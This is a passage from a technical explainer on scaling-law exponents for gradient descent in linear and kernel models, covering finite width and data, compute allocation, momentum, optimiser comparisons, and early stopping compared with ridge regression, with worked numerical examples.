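For $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, the exponent $p$ is 1 and the risk is $1/(3\tau)$ once $\tau$ exceeds a few units. The risk falls from 1.34 at $\tau=0$ to 0.0033 at $\tau=100$ and 0.00033 at $\tau=1{,}000$. At $\tau=100$, the tenth direction retains 0.2 percent of its initial squared error, the 34th about 36 percent, and the 200th about 93 percent.

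The result does not need exact power laws for both $\mu_j$ and the target. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) assume only that the target's total power in directions with curvature below $u$ shrinks as $u^p$. They measure time in gradient steps $T$ and absorb the step size into the curvature. Their proof splits the directions at $u=p\log T/(2T)$. Directions with curvature below $u$ contribute at most about $u^p$, and the rest contribute at most about $e^{-2uT}=T^{-p}$, so the risk falls at least as fast as $(\log T/T)^p$.

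### Why time and data have different exponents

For the same task, the noiseless sample exponent is $\min(a-1,2b)=1.5$ and the time exponent is 1. A model that has learned the first $k$ directions has risk of order $k^{-(a-1)}$, and the exponents differ because the data and time needed to reach $k$ grow at different rates. A sample of $n$ examples determines about $n$ directions, whatever their variance, so doubling $k$ takes twice the data. Gradient descent needs time $1/\mu_k=k^b$ to learn direction $k$, so doubling $k$ takes $2^{1.5}\approx2.8$ times as long. Halving the risk therefore takes twice the training time but only about 1.6 times the examples.

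The sample exponent is capped at $2b$ because even the leading coefficient is shrunk. The time exponent has no such cap, since with unlimited data the leading direction's error vanishes exponentially under gradient flow. The time exponent is therefore larger than the sample exponent for very easy targets, those with $a-1>2b^2$. With $b=1.5$ and $a=6$, for example, the time exponent is 3.3 and the sample exponent is 3. Bordelon and colleagues note that natural data rarely meet even the milder condition $a-1>2b$.

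### Finite samples and finite width

The model that Bordelon and colleagues solve has a target that is linear in a long list of features, with the power laws above. The trained model sees only $m$ random mixtures of those features, a stand-in for a network of finite width whose representation stays fixed. It runs gradient flow on $n$ examples. The vector $v$ of errors in the target's coefficients then obeys, without label noise,

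$$\frac{dv}{d\tau}=-\Big(\tfrac1m A^\top A\Big)\Big(\tfrac1n\Psi^\top\Psi\Big)v,$$

where $A$ is the $m$-row mixing matrix and $\Psi$ contains the features of the $n$ examples. With unlimited $m$ and $n$, the first matrix becomes the identity and the second becomes diagonal with entries $\mu_j$, which recovers the direction-by-direction law. With finite $m$ or $n$ the matrices have low rank, and errors in the directions they miss stay frozen.

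The mean-field equations replace this large random system with two kinds of averaged function. Correlation functions measure how errors at two different times are related, and at equal times they give the test and training losses. Response functions measure how much a small push at one time changes the dynamics later. The response functions depend only on the time elapsed, so a Fourier transform turns their equations into algebra. In the equivalent Laplace form, with $s$ playing the role of $1/\tau$, the fraction of the error left in direction $j$ has the transform

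$$H_j(s)=\frac{1}{s+\mu_jG_nG_m},\qquad G_n=1-\frac{K}{n},\quad G_m=1-\frac{K}{m},\quad K=\sum_j\frac{\mu_jG_nG_m}{s+\mu_jG_nG_m}.$$

Each term of $K$ is near 1 for a direction the model has learned by time $1/s$ and near 0 for one it has not, so $K$ is roughly the number of learned directions. The effective learning rate of direction $j$ is $\mu_j(1-K/n)(1-K/m)$. While $K$ is much smaller than $n$ and $m$, both factors are close to 1 and the risk follows the time law. As $K$ approaches the smaller of $n$ and $m$, learning stalls and the risk levels off. Wider models also learn somewhat faster at every stage, because $1-K/m$ is larger.

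For $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, with unlimited width and no label noise, the equations give a final risk of about $3.8\,n^{-3/2}$, or 0.00012 for 1,000 examples. The time law $1/(3\tau)$ falls to this value at $\tau\approx2{,}800$. Ignoring constants and setting the number of directions learned, $\tau^{1/b}$, equal to $n$ would put the crossover at about 32,000, more than ten times later. Both estimates of the crossover time grow as $n^{3/2}$, but someone planning a run from exponents alone could badly overestimate how long training stays compute-limited.

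Finite data also affect the risk before the plateau. At early times the equations give, for the fraction of the error left in direction $j$,

$$H_j(\tau)\approx e^{-\mu_j\tau}+\frac{c}{\mu_j}\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\Big[1-(1+\mu_j\tau)e^{-\mu_j\tau}\Big],\qquad c=\sum_j\mu_j.$$

The correction is proportional to $1/n$ and $1/m$ for any $a$ and $b$, and initially grows as $\tau^2$. If every run stops at the same early time, the gap between the risk and its large-data limit therefore shrinks with an exponent of 1 for any task. The exponent $a-1$ appears only in long runs. In simulations with $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, the early gap closed as $1/m$ when width varied and as $1/n$ when the number of examples varied, while the late-time risk followed the predicted exponent of 0.5 in both cases. The mean-field curves matched the simulated ones throughout.

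The equations are derived with methods from statistical physics and describe the limit in which $n$, $m$ and the number of target features all grow in proportion. The power laws require a second limit, with infinitely many features from the start. The equations have the same form in this limit, but individual runs fluctuate around their predictions, with a variance that Bordelon and colleagues estimate at order $1/n+1/m$.

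### How reusing examples separates training loss from test loss

In full-batch training, every example influences every update, and the weights gradually adapt to those particular examples. The mean-field theory expresses this as a feedback. The error on a training example equals the error the model would make on a fresh example, minus a term of order $1/n$ that accumulates from the example's own past errors. At the start of training, each example reduces its own error at a rate of about $c/n$, because $c$ is the typical squared length of a feature vector. The gap is then approximately

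$$L(\tau)-\hat L_n(\tau)\approx\frac{2c\,\tau}{n}\,L(0).$$

With $b=1.5$ and 1,000 examples, this is 0.05 percent of the initial loss at $\tau=0.1$. Larger datasets delay the separation in proportion to their size.

Late in training, the gap between training and test loss depends on whether the model can fit all the examples. When $m<n$ it cannot, and the final training loss equals the test loss multiplied by $(1-m/n)^2$. When $m>n$, the training loss goes to zero while the test loss stays at its plateau. In simulations with 128 examples, the training loss fell exponentially once $m$ exceeded $n$, at a rate that depended on the width, and each increase in width improved the test loss by less. The test loss can also rise again late in a run, especially with noisy labels, so there is a best time to stop.

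Transformers trained on Wikipedia text showed a broadly similar pattern. Wider models always had lower loss when trained on 100 million tokens (word pieces) without repetition, but some overfitted and did worse than narrower ones when trained repeatedly on a subset of 5 million tokens. These networks are far from linear, so the comparison supports the qualitative mechanism but gives little evidence about exponents.

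### Dividing compute between width and training time

Suppose that examples are abundant, so only width and time limit the risk. Count compute as Bordelon and colleagues do, which at a constant step size gives $C=m\tau$. Up to constants, the risk is

$$R\approx\tau^{-(a-1)/b}+m^{-(a-1)}.$$

A large model trained briefly wastes parameters, and a small model trained for long wastes time, so the best split keeps the two terms comparable. Equating them gives $\tau=m^b$, and substituting into $C=m\tau=m^{1+b}$ gives

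$$m\propto C^{1/(1+b)},\qquad \tau\propto C^{b/(1+b)},\qquad R\propto C^{-(a-1)/(1+b)}.$$

Minimising the sum exactly gives the same exponents, with the time term $b$ times as large as the width term at the optimum. For $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, the compute exponent is 0.6. With ten times the compute, the model should be 2.5 times as wide and train for 4 times as long, which reduces the risk by a factor of 4. Since $b>1$, training time should grow faster than width, with the two growing equally only as $b$ approaches 1. Bordelon and colleagues note that published rules for language models show a small asymmetry in this direction, and that simple networks trained on images show a larger one.

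They give this compute exponent for all tasks with $a-1<2b$, but that condition is too broad. Their width exponent comes from the error of the model averaged over random mixing matrices, which omits the variation between matrices. When $a-1>b$, this variation is larger than the error of the average model. Even a target that lies entirely along the leading direction keeps an error of order $m^{-b}$, because $m$ random mixtures determine that direction only to this accuracy. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) lists the same $m^{-b}$ floor for a nearly identical model. The compute exponent $(a-1)/(1+b)$ is therefore reliable for $a-1\le b$. The example with $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$ is at the boundary of this range, and the harder tasks typical of natural data are well inside it.

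One such task is telling animals from objects in CIFAR-5M, a dataset of several million small images. For a residual network, Bordelon and colleagues measured the kernel at initialisation and found $b\approx2.0$ and $a-1\approx0.15$, which give a predicted compute exponent of 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the excess risk by only 3 percent. Linearised versions of the network followed this prediction closely. The same networks improved substantially faster when trained normally, with features that change during training.

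One could also use the compute to train several models and average their predictions. In the theory, averaging over $E$ models divides the variance caused by random mixing by $E$ but does not reduce the error that all models of that width share. A single wider model reduces both, so it gives lower risk for the same compute.

This allocation applies to models that cannot fit their training set, since in an overparameterised model sample size limits the risk before width does. Reaching the sample floor then takes a training time of order $n^b$ and a width of at least about $n$, so $m\tau$ grows as $n^{1+b}$. Full-batch training also processes $n$ examples per update, so total compute grows as $n^{2+b}$. With $b=1.5$, training on ten times the data takes about 3,200 times the full-batch compute and lowers the risk by a factor of about 32. The extra compute is a reason to stop earlier even when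 longer training would not increase the risk.

### Step size and finite width

The stability limit on the step size, here $\eta<2/\mu_1$, depends on neither $n$ nor $T$, so it changes only the constant in the time law. The exponent changes when the step size must shrink for longer runs. If $\eta\propto T^{-\xi}$, training time grows only as $T^{1-\xi}$, and the risk falls as $T^{-(1-\xi)p}$. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, found this in one-pass SGD with noisy labels, where the best constant step size is smaller for longer runs. With $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$ it shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, which halves the exponent from 1 to 1/2. Lowering the step size during the run undoes part of this slowdown.

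Stability can also make the largest usable step size depend on the width. When SGD uses small batches, a stable step must be smaller than roughly $1/\sum_j\mu_j$, where $\sum_j\mu_j$ is the squared length of one example's feature vector. This sum converges for $b>1$ but grows as $m^{1-b}$ for $b<1$, and Ferbach and colleagues show that the largest stable step then shrinks accordingly, so a wider model needs more updates to reach the same training time.

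Finite width changes how excess risk depends on training time. Volkova and colleagues represent a model of width $m$ by restricting gradient descent to the first $m$ eigen-directions, which is simpler than random mixing because the model has exactly the most useful directions. They prove that while $\mu_mT\le1$, with the step size again absorbed into $\mu_m$, the excess risk is a floor of order $\mu_m^p$ plus a term that falls as $T^{-p}$ up to logarithms. Once $\mu_mT>1$, the second term falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu_mT}$.

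For power-law spectra the derivation above already contains both phases. The sum now stops at $j=m$, so the integral over $t$ starts at $2\tau m^{-b}$ instead of 0:

$$R(\tau)\approx\frac{m^{-(a-1)}}{a-1}+\frac{(2\tau)^{-p}}{b}\int_{2\tau m^{-b}}^{2\tau}t^{\,p-1}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

The power law holds when $\tau\ll m^b$, because the lower limit of the integral is then negligible. When $\tau\gg m^b$, the integral is exponentially small. For $a=2.5$, $b=1.5$ and $m=100$, the transition is around $\tau=m^b=1{,}000$.

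| Training time $\tau$ | Time term | Width floor | Excess risk | Excess risk with unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0327 | 0.0007 | 0.0333 | 0.0333 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0034 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00067 | 0.00071 | 0.00033 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{-13}$ | 0.00067 | 0.00067 | 0.00003 |

The exponential phase is almost invisible in the risk itself, because by then the floor makes up nearly all of it. Subtracting a fitted floor makes the phase visible, but a power law fitted to the remainder would have far too large an exponent, because the steep decline reflects the model having run out of directions to learn.

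With a finite sample, the training loss of an overparameterised model eventually falls exponentially. The smallest nonzero curvature of the loss is of order $n^{-b}$, so this exponential fall begins after a training time of order $n^b$. For a kernel model, gradient descent comes close to the minimiser in a time of this order. With $b=1.5$, the time is of order 30,000 for 1,000 examples and a million for 10,000.

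### Momentum

Momentum adds a running sum of past gradients to each update. In its standard form, the sum is multiplied by a fixed factor, often 0.9, at every step. With a factor of 0.9, the gradient along a direction with small curvature hardly changes over ten steps, so the sum approaches ten times the current gradient and momentum behaves like gradient descent with a step ten times larger. Momentum therefore lowers the risk by a constant factor of up to $10^p$ but leaves the exponent $p$ unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues prove this equivalence for SGD on the random-feature model and confirm it on small language models.

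The time exponent changes only if the method sums past gradients over a window that lengthens during training. Nesterov's accelerated method does this with a decay factor that approaches 1 as $1-\delta/t$ at step $t$, where $\delta$ is a constant. The window is then proportional to $t$, so the effective step size grows as $t$ and the effective training time as $t^2$. With exact gradients, the time exponent can therefore double to $2p$. Volkova and colleagues instead give it as $p+1$, building on Francis Bach's analysis of quadratic losses. The $p+1$ formula can hold only for $p\ge1$, because any method that adds up $T$ past gradients multiplies the error in each direction by a polynomial of degree $T$ in that direction's curvature, and for these spectra no such polynomial does better than $T^{-2p}$. At $p=1$ both formulas give 2.

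With small batches, the long memory also accumulates gradient noise, and Nesterov's method diverges on the random-feature model. Ferbach and colleagues restore stability by giving the momentum term its own, smaller step size $\eta_{\rm mom}$, a scheme they call dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA). They prove that, up to constant factors, the risk after $t$ updates with batches of one example is the risk of plain SGD with its time variable replaced by

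$$\vartheta(t)=1+2\eta t+\Big(\int_0^t\sqrt{\eta_{\rm mom}(s)}\,ds\Big)^2.$$

A constant momentum step must be of order $1/m$ to be stable. The last term is then about $t^2/m$, which overtakes the ordinary term only after about $m$ updates. After $t$ updates, SGD has used only about $t^{1/b}$ directions. Replacing $m$ with this count gives a better step, $\eta_{\rm mom}\propto t^{-1/b}$, and the integral then makes $\vartheta$ grow as $t^{2-1/b}$. For $b>1$, this raises the time exponent from $p$ to $(2-1/b)\,p$.

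The theorem excludes certain boundary cases, including $a=2.5$ with $b=1.5$. For the nearby task $a=2.6$, the exponent increases from 1.07 to 1.42. Reaching the width floor takes on the order of $m^b$ updates for SGD, $m^{(b+1)/2}$ for the constant momentum step and $m^{b^2/(2b-1)}$ for the decaying one. With $b=1.5$ and $m=10{,}000$, these are about 1,000,000, 100,000 and 32,000 updates.

The proof assumes noise-free labels, simplified differential equations for the dynamics and an idealised random-matrix spectrum. Simulations of the original algorithm agree closely with the result. With noisy labels and $a>b$, a well-chosen step-size schedule already gives SGD the best possible exponent, so no further improvement in the exponent is possible. For $a<b$, Bordelon and Mori found numerically that optimising momentum together with the step size improves on SGD's exponent even with noisy labels,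 but they have no formula for the improvement.

On language data, the direct evidence comes from small models. Ferbach and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with a momentum step decaying as $t^{-\kappa}$. Training diverged for $\kappa$ below 0.6, matched SGD's loss exponent for $\kappa$ of 1 or more, and gave a better exponent in between, with the best result at 0.7. The linear theory predicts this pattern, although nobody had independently measured $b$ for these networks. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) later applies these schedules to transformers with $\kappa=0.85$, which would multiply the time exponent by 1.15 in the linear theory.

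### Optimisers for language models

Optimisers that correct for curvature might also improve the time exponent. If an optimiser learned each direction at a rate proportional to $\mu_j^{1-q}$ instead of $\mu_j$, the time exponent in the linear model would rise from $(a-1)/b$ to $(a-1)/(b(1-q))$. Volkova and colleagues tested five optimisers on language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in more than 250 runs. AdamW, the usual choice, rescales each weight's update using that weight's past gradients. Shampoo and SOAP approximate the curvature of whole weight matrices, while Muon and Scion make each matrix update nearly orthogonal.

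Fitting the standard formula $L=A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}+E$ to each optimiser separately, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the irreducible loss, gave constants and exponents that compensated for each other so strongly that leaving out a single run could shift both. A second fit fixed $A$, $B$, $E$ and both exponents at AdamW's values and gave each optimiser two multipliers, one for $N$ and one for $D$. A data multiplier of 2 means the optimiser gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two.

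| Optimiser | Data exponent $\beta$, separate fit | Data multiplier, OLMo-2 models | Data multiplier, LLaMa models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.57 | 1.75 |

The parameter multipliers were all between 0.95 and 1.02, so the choice of optimiser affected almost only the data term. Part of the advantage disappears when compute is measured in running time. For the OLMo-2 models, SOAP's multiplier for running time was 1.44 and Muon's was 1.01, although Muon also had a parameter multiplier of 1.22 under this measure.

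The shared-exponent formula predicted the 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones with less than half the error of the separate fits, but this does not show that the optimisers have the same exponent. When fitted to the OLMo-2 runs themselves, the shared formula has an error of about 3 in 10,000, compared with roughly 1 in 100,000 for the separate fits. The theory in the same paper also predicts that the optimiser changes the exponent. To reconcile this prediction with a shared exponent, Volkova and colleagues assume that a power law relates the quadratic model's loss to the measured loss, and they choose the power that makes the exponents agree. Such a transformation could make any two exponents agree, so it is not evidence that they are equal.

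Their runs also cover too narrow a range to settle the matter. At each model size, the number of tokens ranged from 30 to 200 per parameter, a factor of less than 7. Over that range, a difference of 0.1 between two exponents changes the data term by about 20 percent, which a slightly different constant can largely offset.

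## How stopping early changes the exponents

When a linear model trains on noisy labels, the excess risk falls at first and then rises. Yao and colleagues explain this by comparing two gradient descent paths that start from the zero predictor. Gradient descent on the population risk converges to the target. Gradient descent on $n$ examples stays close to the first path early in training, then drifts towards a predictor that also fits the noise. The distance from the first path to the target is the bias, and the gap between the paths is the variance. Bias falls with training time and variance grows, so there is a best stopping time $\tau^*$, which grows as a power of $n$ with its own exponent.

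### Bias and variance as functions of training time

The bias is the risk that would remain with unlimited examples. It is of order $\tau^{-(a-1)/b}$, with the constant derived earlier. For the variance, consider a single eigen-direction. If training ran forever, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ would shift the learned coefficient by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/n$. By time $\tau$, gradient flow has covered a fraction $1-e^{-\mu_j\tau}$ of the distance to its endpoint, so it has absorbed the same fraction of the shift. Adding the two kinds of error over all directions gives

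$$R(\tau)\approx\sum_j j^{-a}e^{-2\mu_j\tau}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_j\big(1-e^{-\mu_j\tau}\big)^2 .$$

The terms of the second sum are close to 1 for the roughly $\tau^{1/b}$ directions that the model has learned, and close to 0 for the rest. The variance is therefore of order $\sigma^2\tau^{1/b}/n$. Replacing the sum with an integral gives the constant $\Gamma(1-1/b)\,(2-2^{1/b})$, which is 1.11 for $b=1.5$.

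This formula treats the directions as independent, which is accurate while the number of learned directions is far below $n$. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) also prove that the variance grows. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, they show that if the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law, the expected risk at every iteration is at least $\frac14\min(1,\sigma^2\tau^{1/b}/n)$. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) bounds the variance by a similar count of learned directions, with $\min(1,\tau\hat\mu_j)$ in place of the squared fraction, where $\hat\mu_j$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs.

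Ignoring constants, bias and variance are equal when $\tau^{-(a-1)/b}=\sigma^2\tau^{1/b}/n$. Solving for $\tau$ and substituting back gives

$$\tau^*\propto\Big(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{b/a},\qquad R(\tau^*)\propto\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{(a-1)/a}.$$

For $n=10^6$, $\sigma^2=1$, $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, setting all constants to 1 gives a best stopping time of $10^{3.6}\approx4{,}000$ and a risk of about $10^{-3.6}\approx2.5\times10^{-4}$. With the constants included, the risk is $1/(3\tau)+1.11\,\tau^{2/3}/10^6$, which reaches its minimum of $3.4\times10^{-4}$ at $\tau\approx2{,}470$.

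| Training time $\tau$ | Bias ($\times10^{-4}$) | Variance ($\times10^{-4}$) | Excess risk ($\times10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.33 | 0.24 | 33.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| 2,470 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 3.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 5.13 | 5.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 23.81 | 23.85 |

When the excess risk is at its minimum, the variance is $a-1$ times the bias, or 1.5 times here. At that point the model has learned about 200 directions from a million examples. Fitting the training labels exactly would take a training time of order $n^b=10^9$, and by then the variance would be of the same order as $\sigma^2$.

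### A different sample exponent for each stopping schedule

If training runs for $\tau=n^c$ at every sample size $n$, the bias falls as $n^{-c(a-1)/b}$ and the variance as $n^{-(1-c/b)}$. The risk falls at the slower of these two rates. As $c$ increases from zero, the measured exponent therefore rises linearly to $(a-1)/a$ at $c=b/a$, then declines linearly to zero at $c=b$. The table lists the exponents for two tasks, both with $b=1.5$.

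| Training | Stopping time or penalty | Sample exponent | $a=2.5$ | $a=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, to convergence | $\tau\gg n^b$ | $\min(a-1,\,2b)$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| Noisy labels, to convergence | $\tau\gg n^b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy labels, stopped too early | $\tau=n^c$, $c<b/a$ | $c(a-1)/b$ | 0.2 for $c=0.2$ | 0.67 for $c=0.2$ |
| Noisy labels, stopped too late | $\tau=n^c$, $b/a<c<b$ | $1-c/b$ | 0.33 for $c=1$ | 0.33 for $c=1$ |
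| Noisy labels, stopped at the best time | $\tau\propto n^{b/a}$ | $(a-1)/a$ | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Noisy labels, tuned ridge | best $\lambda$ for each $n$ | $\min\!\big(\tfrac{a-1}{a},\,\tfrac{2b}{2b+1}\big)$ | 0.6 | 0.75 |

With noisy labels, gradient descent stopped at the best time has the exponent that Caponnetto and De Vito proved optimal, while the same algorithm run to convergence has an exponent of zero.

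Stopping early cannot improve the exponent when the labels are clean. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that, at every stopping time $\tau$, the risk of gradient descent is at least the bias of the fully trained predictor plus the variance of ridge regression with penalty $1/\tau$, up to a constant factor. For power-law spectra and targets, this bias scales as $n^{-\min(a-1,2b)}$, which is the noiseless rate in the table. The proof assumes that the data's components are independent, with light tails and symmetric distributions.

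There is also no reason to stop early when a noisy dataset is too small for its noise to matter, because the formula for $\tau^*$ then gives a time longer than training needs to converge.

### Is early stopping the same as ridge regression?

Statisticians often describe early stopping as ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=1/\tau$. The two methods shrink coefficients similarly. Ridge leaves a fraction $\lambda/(\mu_j+\lambda)$ of the $j$-th coefficient unlearned, and gradient flow leaves $e^{-\mu_j\tau}$. The table compares these fractions at $\tau=100$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

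| Eigenvalue $\mu_j$ | Unlearned under gradient flow | Unlearned under ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

The two methods differ most in the leading directions, where gradient flow leaves almost no error and ridge leaves an error proportional to $\lambda$.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) turned this comparison into a bound in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. For every $x\ge0$, $e^{-x}\le1/(1+x)$ and $1-e^{-x}\le1.2985\,x/(1+x)$. With $x=\mu_j\tau$, the first inequality implies that the bias of gradient flow never exceeds that of ridge, and the second that its variance is at most $1.2985^2\approx1.69$ times as large. The risk of gradient flow is then at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every $\tau$. This holds for any target when the risk is the error in the coefficients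 or in the predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over targets whose coefficients have no preferred direction.

Wu and colleagues extended the result, with a larger constant, to new inputs and targets with strong and weak directions. For any ridge penalty, gradient descent has a stopping time at which its risk is at most a constant multiple of the ridge risk. The constant depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and on how heavy-tailed the data are. The reverse is false, because ridge can be worse than gradient descent by a power of $n$.

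For hard targets, ridge and gradient flow have the same exponent. In the running example with $a=2.5$, ridge at $\lambda=1/\tau$ has twice the bias of gradient flow, and gradient flow has 1.37 times the variance of ridge. When each is tuned separately on a million examples, the best risk is $3.7\times10^{-4}$ for ridge, at $\lambda\approx1/4{,}500$, and $3.4\times10^{-4}$ for gradient flow.

Once $a-1$ exceeds $2b$, the largest part of ridge's bias comes from shrinking the leading coefficients, which also caps the noiseless exponent at $2b$. This part is of order $\lambda^2$ however smooth the target is. Minimising $\lambda^2+\sigma^2\lambda^{-1/b}/n$ gives $\lambda\propto n^{-b/(2b+1)}$ and a risk of order $n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$. Statisticians call this ceiling on the exponent saturation. Yao and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that gradient descent does not saturate, but they compared upper bounds,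 and their own rates were not optimal. Wu and colleagues report that the first formal proof that ridge saturates came only in 2023, and they prove that gradient descent stopped at $\tau=n^{b/a}$ reaches the optimal exponent for every $b>1$ and every degree of smoothness.

With $a=6$, $b=1.5$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a million examples, gradient flow reaches its lowest risk, about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, at $\tau^*\approx30$. The best ridge penalty is about $1/310$, much weaker than $1/\tau^*$, because a stronger one would distort the leading coefficients. Ridge therefore fits the noise in about 40 directions, compared with about 10 for gradient flow, and its risk is four times as high. Setting the penalty to $1/30$, following the usual rule $\lambda=1/\tau$, would give a risk of about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, a hundred times that of gradient flow. The rule is a good guide to which directions a stopped run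 has learned, but a poor way to choose a ridge penalty for smooth targets.

Ridge can also have lower risk than early stopping, though only by a constant factor. If all the target's coefficients have the same typical size, the target's power along each direction is proportional to the eigenvalue, so $a=b$. Ridge with the right penalty is then the best possible estimator, and Ali and colleagues prove that optimally stopped gradient flow has between 1 and 1.22 times its risk. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.004. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that gradient descent without a penalty matches optimal ridge only in degenerate cases, even with the best stopping time. That result compares risks down to the constant, so it is consistent with equal exponents.

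Raskutti and colleagues note that solving a kernel ridge problem takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for each penalty tried, while each gradient update takes on the order of $n^2$, and a single run of gradient descent passes through every stopping time.

The gap between stopping early and training to convergence is larger for logistic regression than for squared error, the loss considered so far. An overparameterised logistic model can always lower its training loss by making its weights bigger, so the weights grow without limit. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that the excess logistic risk vanishes with early stopping but diverges at convergence. Early-stopped gradient descent also needs only polynomially many examples to classify almost as well as possible, while any predictor that fits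 every training label needs exponentially many.

### Noise in the updates instead of the labels

Noise can also enter through the training algorithm. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, trained a kernel model on clean labels by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with fresh random noise of strength $2/\beta$ continually added to the weights. The kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent $b$, and the target's coefficients all have the same typical size, so $a=b$.

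Their loss is summed over examples. Writing $t$ for the training time in that convention, they find

$$\text{bias}\propto(nt)^{-(b-1)/b},\qquad \text{variance}\propto\frac{1}{\beta}\,n^{-(b-1)/b}\,t^{1/b},\qquad t^*=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{b-1}{b}.$$

The best stopping time depends on the noise and the spectrum but not on the number of examples or features, a result that Kramp and colleagues call surprising. Most of the surprise disappears after a change of units. The training time for an averaged loss is $\tau=nt$, and in terms of $\tau$ the laws become

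$$\text{bias}\propto\tau^{-(b-1)/b},\qquad \text{variance}\propto\frac{\tau^{1/b}}{\beta n},\qquad \tau^*=\frac{b-1}{2b}\,\beta n.$$

These are the laws for label noise, with $a=b$ and $1/\beta$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The best stopping time now grows in proportion to $n$, as $(n/\sigma^2)^{b/a}$ does when $a=b$. For $b=1.5$, $\beta=1$ and a million examples, the best stopping time is about 167,000. The risk at the best stopping time falls as $(\beta n)^{-(b-1)/b}$.

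$n$ drops out of $t^*$ partly because the loss is summed and partly because the target has $a=b$. For general $a$, the same variance law gives a stopping time in summed units that scales as $n^{b/a-1}$. This time shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ when $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, and it grows with $n$ whenever $a<b$.

The strength of the noise also depends on the units of time. In averaged time it is $2/(\beta n)$, so with $\beta$ fixed, the noise weakens as $1/n$ as the dataset grows. If the noise strength in averaged time stayed constant instead, the variance would be of order $\tau^{1/b}$ for every $n$, and a larger dataset would not lower the best achievable risk.

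In simulations with 100 examples, 100 features and $b=1.5$, the best stopping time varied linearly with $\beta$, as predicted. In a second set of simulations with 1,000 features and several sample sizes, the bias and variance curves followed their power laws well, but the finite number of features added a correction of order $1{,}000^{-1/2}$ that was too large to neglect. Stronger weight decay limited the rise in risk late in training but hardly changed the position or height of the minimum.

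Kramp and colleagues derive the exponents using two approximations. They replace the random matrix of feature products with its average, which leaves out the slowdown that finite samples cause, and they assume that the Langevin noise dominates the variance. Their appendix sets up the equations for static label noise but doesn't derive exponents from them. The exponents still match the label-noise laws above, which is a useful check because the two calculations start from different sources of noise.

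### What a wrong stopping time costs

The formula for $\tau^*$ involves $a$, $b$ and $\sigma^2$, and an experimenter usually knows none of them. Suppose the run stops at $s\tau^*$ instead of $\tau^*$. Since the variance at the optimum is $a-1$ times the bias, the risk changes by the factor

$$\frac{R(s\tau^*)}{R(\tau^*)}=\frac1a\,s^{-(a-1)/b}+\frac{a-1}{a}\,s^{1/b}.$$

For $a=2.5$ and $b=1.5$, stopping at half the best time raises the risk by 18 percent, and stopping at twice the best time raises it by 15 percent. Stopping ten times too early multiplies the risk by 4.1, and stopping ten times too late multiplies it by 2.8. For large errors, stopping too late raises the risk less than stopping too early when $a>2$, and the reverse holds when $a<2$. The kernel that Bordelon and colleagues measured on CIFAR-5M, with $a\approx1.15$ and $b\approx2$, is an extreme case of $a<2$. If the labels were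 noisy, a tenfold error in either direction would raise the risk by less than 15 percent.

Using a wrong value $a'$ in place of $a$ in the rule $\tau=n^{b/a}$ lowers the sample exponent, whereas a constant-factor error in $\tau$ leaves it unchanged. If $a'>a$, runs stop too early and the exponent drops to $(a-1)/a'$. If $a'<a$, they stop too late and it drops to $(a'-1)/a'$. For example, when $a=2.5$, using $a'=2$ or $a'=3$ lowers the exponent from 0.6 to 0.5, and using $a'=4$ lowers it to 0.375.

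The rule proposed by Yao and colleagues is an example of the first case. For the running example it gives $\tau\propto n^{1/3}$, and their bound on the risk falls as $n^{-1/3}$, the exponent for a run that stops too early with $c=1/3$. The rule stops too early because it balances the bias against a bound on the variance that grows as $\tau^2/n$, much faster than the true $\tau^{1/b}/n$. They also allow step sizes that shrink as $T^{-\theta}$. This raises the number of updates before stopping to $n^{1/(3(1-\theta))}$ but leaves the best training time unchanged, so a constant step size needs the fewest updates.

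### Choosing the stopping time from the data

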